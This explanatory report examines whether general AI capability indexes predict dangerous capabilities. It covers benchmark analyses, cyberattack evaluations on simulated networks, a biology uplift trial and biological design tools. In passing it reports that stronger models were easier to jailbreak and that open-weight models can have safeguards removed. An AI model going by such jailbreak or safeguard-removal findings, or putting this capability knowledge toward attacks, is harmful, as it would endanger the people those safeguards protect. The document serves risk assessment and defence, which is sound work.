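The formula assumes that one number captures a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case", as Ho and colleagues write. They chose it because it was simple and they wanted to see whether it would still give useful results. It mostly does. The predictions explain an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

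The index also predicts METR's time horizons for software tasks better than most single benchmarks do. It explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. Both the index and the time horizons have risen over the years, so some of that agreement comes from the shared trend.

Some of the index's prediction errors are noise, but others follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

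In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns across the whole table by running a principal component analysis on benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like an average.

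The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, such as operating a computer or building a factory in the game Factorio. Its weights were negative for understanding video, judging physical scenes by sight and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. Burnham named the component *Claudiness*. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

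GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini were both at the low end of Claudiness, so it describes the kind of abilities a model has rather than its overall strength. This matters when assessing whether a model could carry out an attack by itself, because if two models have the same index value, the more Claude-like one will probably be better at the long, practical tasks that such an attack involves.

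Burnham's analysis may have overlooked other dimensions. Many scores were missing, and he estimated each one from five similar models. This probably makes models look more alike than they are, so one model's unusual strength in a single subject is harder to see.

### Four axes, with people as test-takers

A single scale fits the scores much worse when human results are included. Ordinary people get almost everything right on VPCT, a test of simple physics in pictures, while skilled people from other fields get only about 22% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on VPCT. A single scale can't rank GPQA Diamond as the harder test for people and VPCT as the harder test for models, because it assigns each test only one difficulty.

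In 2026, other researchers extended the index to four axes and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Their formula replaces the single capability with a weighted sum of four abilities:

expected score = g + (1 − g) σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, d is the difficulty, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each λ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability.

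| Axis | Some of the tests that define it | Best models in late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
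| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on them |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a single axis. But the data included people, whose results don't fit a single scale well, so this doesn't show that the models differ from one another in four ways.

The data were too sparse to determine the axes. Only 6% of the table had scores, and repeated runs of the fit found two different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release usually improves on the one before it. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, average people still ranked above the best models in fluid intelligence.

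The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which can't happen when a pathway to harm requires all the abilities together. The researchers tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities together, but the fit did not converge. An assessor therefore can't use this formula with these four levels to predict whether a model could complete an attack.

### Rankings that reverse

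The leading models of September 2026 show how much the choice of tests can matter. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI and on single-subject versions of it. Epoch AI puts these versions on the same scale as the general index, so a software value of 167 means that a model does as well on software benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 167. The table also gives results from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

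| Measure | Published by | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, general | Lee | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, software engineering | Lee | 164 | 167 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | OpenAI | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | OpenAI | 74.1% | 67.4% |

Astra led the general index but trailed Anthropic's model by three points on software and by almost eight percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. OpenAI ran the tests of Astra itself and had an interest in it scoring well, which makes the results in Anthropic's favour more convincing.

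Even within software engineering, models don't have a single ranking. Fable 5.1 led on Epoch AI's software index, but in OpenAI's table Astra led on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The same table shows a much larger reversal between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Fable 5.1. Gemini won on DeepSWE, 73.8% to 67.4%, but lost on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 19.1% to 55.8%. An assessor who had only one of those results could easily be wrong about which model is better at writing software in general.

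Under the one-capability formula, a lead can be large on one test and small on another because slopes differ, but the order can't change because every curve rises with capability. A reversal must come from noise, differences in how testers ran the models, or abilities that the single number leaves out. Noise could explain Astra's two-point lead on Terminal-Bench, but is very unlikely to explain the 37-point gap between Gemini and Fable on the same test.

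Rival indexes can also rank closely matched models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 first and Astra second on its own Intelligence Index on 4 September, then reported a tie five days later. OpenAI's announcement cites an older version of the same index, in which Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead on both indexes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it reached an ECI of 174, eight points above Astra's September value. It scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. When models score close together, their order depends mostly on which tests an index includes.

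### Equal steps and "twice the progress"

An assessor may want to know whether a new model is better and by how much. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the equal steps come from the formula, not from anything known about AI. Temperature has equal steps, so going from 10°C to 20°C is as large an increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. The designers of the classical IQ tests fit people's ranks to a bell curve, so the equal steps in IQ result from that choice. Nobody has established that going from 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

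In the ECI, the S-shaped curve likewise determines how much each improvement counts. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would give these improvements different sizes, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at the top and bottom, which fitted the scores about as well.

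Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If models improve by less each year but each new benchmark separates them more finely, the scores could keep rising steadily. Distinguishing this from real progress with the formula requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

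Some evidence fits this concern. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. Epoch AI's finding that the index began to rise faster in 2024 may therefore partly reflect a change in the tests. Lewis says his analysis is far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks could really be steeper and the method could be adjusting for that correctly.

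The paper's figures show how a phrase such as "twice the progress" can mislead. On its scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65. That puts o1-mini about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (0.56 of 1.05). Changing the scale's zero or units, as Epoch AI did, doesn't change that fraction.

But Ho and colleagues also give a formula that converts capability into a time horizon:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

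By this formula, o1-mini's time horizon is about 8 times GPT-4's, and GPT-5's is about 48 times GPT-4's. Measured in hours, o1-mini is therefore only about 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with about half on the index, although the models rank in the same order on both scales. Someone who says that AI made twice as much progress this year as last year has to say what the units are and why they matter for the harm in question.

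A single measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks has problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using *perplexity* to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, and better predictions bring it closer to 1.

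The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It leaves out the later training that turned language models into reasoning models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same in OpenAI's figures, although nearly three years separate them. An assessor relying on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

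### One ability or many

Whichever number an assessor uses, it will remain a good guide to untested abilities only if abilities keep rising together. Burnham gives two possible explanations of why they have so far.

In what he calls the "deep" world, the common-cause claim is true, and a developer can only raise the one underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, each of many abilities takes separate work to improve. They rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work.

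Benchmark scores look much the same whether one general capability raises them all or developers improve each capability separately, so a strong first component can't show which is happening. Krakauer and Zhu found that correlations remained after adjusting for release date, but that doesn't settle it either, because a developer with more money can do more of the separate work.

The best evidence for the deep explanation is how language models first became successful. Developers trained them to predict largely unselected text from the web, and the models beat specialised systems at many language tasks without developers having to work on each one separately. Against this, Burnham mentions AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. He also takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding and its models became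 excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

That gap has since narrowed. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, ahead of the 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The scores are consistent with two explanations: Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or its other work may have carried over.

Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 21.4% to 52.6%, and the score on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, rose from 17.4% to 31.4%. FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 87.8%, and DeepSWE fell slightly, from 69.9% to 67.4%. If a single ability had improved, all four scores should have risen, though some perhaps only a little. The fall on DeepSWE is small enough to be noise, but the pattern still looks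 more like the result of separate work on particular skills.

Developers' spending also suggests that capability has more than one dimension. They are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be an odd use of money if every improvement spread to everything else. Burnham considers this stronger evidence than Claudiness, but adds that training on specialised tasks could still generalise very well.

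His proposed test is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training, then check whether its scores correlate with general capability. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world they shouldn't, because no developer has worked on that skill.

Outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for it. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. If people mostly hear about those benchmarks, the correlation will look weaker than it is.

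A developer could avoid the first difficulty by training a copy of a model on one skill and measuring which other abilities change. If training the copy to find software bugs also made it better at biology and persuasion, that would be good evidence for a shared ability.

If the deep explanation is right, a developer can't make a model much better at hacking without making it better at most other things, so a rise in the index should give some warning of the risk. If the contingent explanation is right, hacking and other abilities have risen together because developers chose to improve both. A developer could instead improve hacking alone by collecting hacking tasks, rewarding successful break-ins and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. A company that sells security tools, or a government that wants cyberweapons, might do this.

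The change would barely move the index. Suppose an index were a plain average of 41 standardised scores, including one for hacking. Raising the hacking score by two standard deviations would raise the average by 2/41, or about 0.05. The effect on the ECI could be even smaller, because many of the cyber benchmarks Epoch AI follows count only towards a separate cyber index.

Astra may be a partial example. Its general ECI was only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On OpenAI's internal test of exploiting recent software vulnerabilities, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%, while on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark, Sol scored 59.9% and Astra 60.3%. The deep explanation could account for this if the hacking test has a steep slope and LifeSciBench an almost flat one, and the contingent explanation could if OpenAI trained Astra more on hacking than on biology. Either way, an assessor who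 knew only about the four-point rise could not have told which of the two abilities had changed.

If the contingent explanation is right, there is also a benefit for safety, because a developer could leave a dangerous skill out of training and still improve the rest of the model. Both explanations are probably partly right, with pretraining producing broad gains and later training on particular tasks producing narrower ones. Because a developer can aim that later training at a single skill, an assessor should ask what the model has been trained on since its last assessment and retest any dangerous capability that this training could have improved, even if the index has hardly changed.

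## Checking the index against dangerous capabilities

To find out which dangerous capabilities a general index predicts, researchers need a group of models with both an index value and a score on the dangerous capability. They have plenty of such data for written tests of hazardous knowledge, less for cyberattacks, and almost none for help with laboratory work.

### Hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared these scores with the models' results on WMDP, a set of questions that test knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

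The capabilities score's rank correlations with the WMDP tests of hazardous knowledge were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cyber. (The paper reports them as negative because it counts a high WMDP score as unsafe.) Training compute predicted the results about equally well, with correlations of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86. The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. The hazardous-knowledge tests therefore correlated with the capabilities score about as strongly as a typical ordinary benchmark does.

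Even with a rank correlation of 0.86, the index would put about one pair of models in six in the wrong order, if the two scores are jointly normal. The correlations are probably high partly because the models differed so much in size, from half a billion parameters to 70 billion and more.

Leading models are harder to rank this way. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) used WMDP's chemistry questions to compare four leading models of 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The models almost never refused these multiple-choice questions, so refusals don't explain the gap. On other chemical hazard tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models of many families and sizes scored so high that the tests barely distinguished them, leaving little variation for an index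 to predict.

A general index is much worse at predicting whether a model will misuse its knowledge or share it with someone who will. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models were slightly easier to jailbreak (talk out of refusing), with correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between capability and resistance to jailbreaking. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' general ratings of models and the models' tendency to act safely.

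*FUSE* (2026) scored 12 models separately on hazardous knowledge and on defence against misuse. The two scores correlated at 0.56, with a wide 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same level of hazardous knowledge but were 29.7 points apart on a 100-point defence scale. Since these studies conflict on whether stronger models are safer, an assessor has to measure safeguards directly.

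### A simulated network attack

Cyberattacks provide a stricter test of the index because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it contains almost no cyber benchmarks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. A model starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, to take over the network. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes all the steps can therefore attack a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in, but may still fail against a well-defended one.

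AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 runs, though Digital Today had earlier reported 2 of 10. On the general ECI, GPT-5.5 is only about three points above Opus 4.6.

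One explanation is that GPT-5.5 has a separate hacking ability that the index doesn't measure. Another is that success on a long attack rises steeply with general capability. If an attack takes 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance p of getting each one right, it completes the attack with probability p³², which is about 3% when p is 90% and 27% when p is 96%. A small improvement in reliability, which might add a few points to a general index, can therefore make a model much more likely to complete a long attack.

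Real attacks don't have 32 equally hard steps. Under this formula, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 21% of the time, yet Opus 4.6 finished none of its 10 runs. That would happen by chance about 9% of the time, but a few especially hard steps would also explain it. A model that can just manage those steps would do far better than one that just fails them, so this is another way a small gain in general capability could have a large effect.

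There were also too few attempts to measure the difference precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to finish and had three successes between them, GPT-5.5 would have all three about 10% of the time.

Mythos Preview provides some evidence for the steep response. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). But the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic's general progress jumped by a similar amount, in which case the cyber jump needs no separate explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, likewise thought that the model was roughly on the general trend, given its larger size and the time since its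 predecessors, but that its cyber skills had crossed a threshold and become frightening. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has no general index value for the early version of Mythos Preview that some testers used.

The steep response is almost as troublesome for an assessor as a separate ability. In both cases, a rise of three index points can separate a model that gets halfway through an attack from one that completes it. But the steep response allows some warning, because an assessor who has tested enough models can estimate where the steep part begins.

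"Cyber" also covers several abilities. Epoch AI separates finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Its lead in finding weaknesses is less certain, because companies also spent far more money looking for them after its release. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on AISI's hardest set of isolated hacking tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, but The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that the gap is within the margin of error.

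Scores on the simulated attack also depend on how many tokens, or pieces of words, the model may read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the software compresses earlier text so that a model can work for that long. An assessor should therefore compare models at the same token limit and remember that a determined attacker may pay for a higher one.

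A model can also change under the same name. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. An index value calculated for the earlier version would not have indicated this change.

### How far open models lag

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The time such models take to match the best closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare. If all abilities rose together, this lag would be about the same for each.

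AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on isolated hacking tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated attacks. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of only about three months, on average, for its general index.

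The two organisations calculate the lag differently, and AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Even so, a prediction based on the general lag of when hackers would get a given cyber capability in 2025 would probably have been months too early. For another capability, the prediction could be too late. AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its cyber results, so its figure can't be used to predict when open models will match the frontier in biology or persuasion.

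DeepSeek V4-Pro's results are the clearest evidence that a single number is not enough even within cyber. The model matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, on The Last Ones. A steep curve can't explain this, because it can exaggerate the gap between two models but can't reverse their order. V4-Pro probably lacks something that long attacks need and short tasks don't, though AISI can't tell whether it gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it's doing over a long task. AISI also treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the isolated tasks, because it has only a few.

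Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is another open model whose weaknesses a general ranking could hide. British and American government testers found that it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was well behind the leading US models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The article suggests distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a possible reason for the gap. That would make sense if the outputs covered common tasks well but rarely showed how to write an exploit.

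A capability index also leaves out price, which matters for risk. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model has some chance of success, but when one success is enough, that model may be more useful even though it is weaker.

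### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models have done very well on written biology tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first matched PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and later exceeded them by up to 60%. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet.

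*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work rather than just plan it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

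The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The group with AI did better on most of the smaller measures. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately reduce the chance of success or greatly increase it.

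The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the central tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let most novices do this work, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

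Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why exam results were a poor guide. Experts write the exam questions in technical language, so the model doesn't have to work out what a confused beginner needs. A novice may also miss wrong answers, which the models often gave about materials. Much laboratory skill is physical and easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some participants may not have known how to get good help, though those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

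CSIS proposes judging a capability by how much it weakens a constraint on a particular person's ability to cause harm. For the novices in the trial, knowledge was only one constraint, and better answers left the others mostly in place. The same answers could matter more to a trained virologist, but the trial doesn't provide an estimate for trained virologists. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the real task would be harder for a novice than the one in the trial.

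None of this shows how real-world help changes with the index. Participants could switch between models, and there has been only one trial, with one generation of models, which isn't enough to fit a line. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to learn whether ten more index points would turn a 1.4-fold gain into a threefold one. Until then, a high index value is a reason to worry about help with biology, but it can't be converted into an amount of help.

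### Checking the residuals

An assessor can run the same kind of check on any dangerous capability for which several models have scores. The assessor predicts each model's score from the index and examines the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

1. Collect models that have both an index value and a score on the dangerous capability. Use the same token budget and tools for all of them, and don't count refusals as failures.
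2. Fit a line to the log odds of success, where s is the score as a fraction and r is the residual: ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × index + r. A large b means that the response is steep. A large r means that the index is missing something.
3. Leave out the model under assessment when fitting the line, then predict its score.
4. Compare the likely size of the error with the distance to the level at which a harm pathway opens.

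Fitting the line to models 1 to 5 in the invented example below gives a + b × index = −0.73 + 0.204 × (index − 150).

| Model | Index | Predicted cyber score | Actual cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 146 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 150 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 154 | 52% | 55% |
| 5 | 158 | 71% | 70% |
| New model | 156 | 62% | 85% |

The predicted score rises fairly steeply with the index, from 33% at 150 to 47% at 153. But the first five models all stay close to the line, while the new model's odds of success are about 3.4 times what the index predicts. An assessor who ranked models by the index would put the new model below model 5, although it is much better at cyberattacks.

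Before testing the new model, the assessor could have seen that the index wasn't precise enough. With only five models to fit, the 95% interval for the new model's score runs from 49% to 74%. If a pathway to harm opened at 70%, the assessor could not have used the index to rule out that the model would reach it, despite the very close fit.

Residuals are more informative when they follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models have mostly done better at software than expected from their general index, and worse at mathematics. An assessor could use this pattern to correct the prediction for the next Claude model, but the correction may soon be out of date, because the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general index.

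Epoch AI's separate cyber index already provides a way to do this check, with the gap between a model's cyber and general values as the residual. However, Epoch AI scales all its subject indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The gap can therefore reveal a sudden jump by one model, but not a steady drift in which every new model is better at hacking than its general capability suggests. To detect such a drift, the assessor should calculate residuals from the original test scores and see whether they rise with release date.

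A large residual on a single test may be noise, so the assessor should check whether a second test of the same ability leaves a similar residual. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for agent-safety tests by removing the part of each score that general knowledge predicts and correlating the rest. Two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests still correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, so both probably measured something that general knowledge doesn't predict.

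The same study shows that correlations from a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many dangerous capabilities have scores for no more than seven comparable models. For those capabilities, the assessor should test the new model directly, even if the residuals look small.

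A small residual is also less useful when the test is a poor measure of the dangerous capability. The index might predict written virology scores almost perfectly and still not predict well what a novice can do in a laboratory with a model's help, because the written scores don't predict that well either.

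## Assessing narrow systems

A narrow system, such as a game engine or a biology tool, has no results on most of the tests in a general index. R, the biology system in the invented example, has scores only for reasoning (5) and biology (90). Counting its missing cyber and autonomy scores as zero gives it a mean of 23.75, while leaving them out gives 47.5. Leaving out reasoning as well, because R was not built to reason, gives 90, which puts R ahead of P at 70. R's abilities are the same in all three cases. Counting missing scores as zero is the worst choice for risk assessment because it hides the high biology score that makes R worth assessing.

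A more sophisticated index doesn't solve this. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores, so R wouldn't appear on their scale. If R had taken several more biology tests and done well, their formula would count the results toward general capability and overestimate R's hacking ability.

Even the biology scores of a language model and a narrow tool may not be comparable. Biology tests for language models usually consist of written questions. A tool that takes a protein's shape and returns an amino acid sequence can't answer them, however good its sequences are. An assessor therefore needs tests designed for the tool.

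### Biological design tools

The most important real systems like R are *biological design tools*. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* for systems that learn from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. Some related tools only predict things such as a protein's shape or a mutation's effect. Others generate new proteins, genes or longer stretches of genome. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

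Sandbrink argues that language models mainly lower barriers to causing harm by making existing knowledge available to more people, while design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they could let skilled people make something worse than they could before. Together, the two could make the worst outcomes more severe and put them within reach of more people. Ranking both kinds of system on a single scale would require weighing the number of people who could cause harm against the size of the harm.

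The distinction between language models and design tools may not last. Sandbrink expects that design tools could also lower barriers if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and that language models with extra training on biological data could become the best design tools. In 2023, he called most of the risks speculative. He also cites a 2022 report by Urbina and colleagues showing that an AI drug-discovery tool could design plausible new toxic chemicals.

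### RAND's index

In 2025, the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that rates biological tools by their potential for misuse. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the researchers built it:

1. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments.
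2. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them through a literature search and the rest through experts and targeted searches.
3. They picked out 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 of these to cover a variety of tasks and designs.
4. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the results.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. Several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source.

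The Red group is 23% of the 57 tools, but the researchers selected those tools for their advanced capabilities, so the share among all 1,131 is probably much lower. The combined score also isn't a measure of capability, because a moderately capable tool that anyone can download may deserve a worse rating than a more capable one that a drug company keeps private. Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools need deeper testing, including controlled attempts to misuse them.

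The index covers systems that the usual single scales leave out. Zakaria points out that many biological tools need only modest computing power and open data, so a limit on training compute won't cover them. Their developers are spread across 76 countries, and nobody can recall a tool after an open release.

### What a tool leaves to its user

A design tool produces a computer file. For harm to follow, someone has to choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, judge which outputs are worth pursuing, obtain materials and do the laboratory work. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) notes that designs from current tools often still need extensive filtering, laboratory screening and validation.

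Some of the missing knowledge isn't written down. Sandbrink distinguishes physical skills, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, from undocumented adjustments to a procedure that an expert could explain if asked. An AI assistant could help with those adjustments but would do little for the physical skills. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose lead scientist failed at a key laboratory step despite having a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did poorly with or without AI, which also suggests that unwritten knowledge is a real barrier.

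Defenders can intervene when someone tries to obtain the physical materials for an attack. Turning a biological design into a physical agent requires synthetic DNA, so Sandbrink recommends that governments make the companies that sell it screen the orders they receive.

### When a general model operates the tool

Another AI system could supply some of what the tool lacks. Suppose a pathway to harm requires biology 85, reasoning 60 and autonomy 65. P scores 70 on all axes, so it falls 15 points short on biology. R is strong enough in biology but falls 55 points short on reasoning and 65 on autonomy. If P can operate R perfectly, the pair has the better of the two scores on each axis:

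| | Reasoning | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 23.75 |
| P operating R | 70 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 75 |

The pathway is closed to each system alone and open to the pair by 5 points. Separate assessments of P and R could both have been accurate and still have missed this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives the same warning about real systems and recommends evaluating agents and tools in combination. (An *agent* here is a general model with software that lets it plan, use tools and carry out many steps.)

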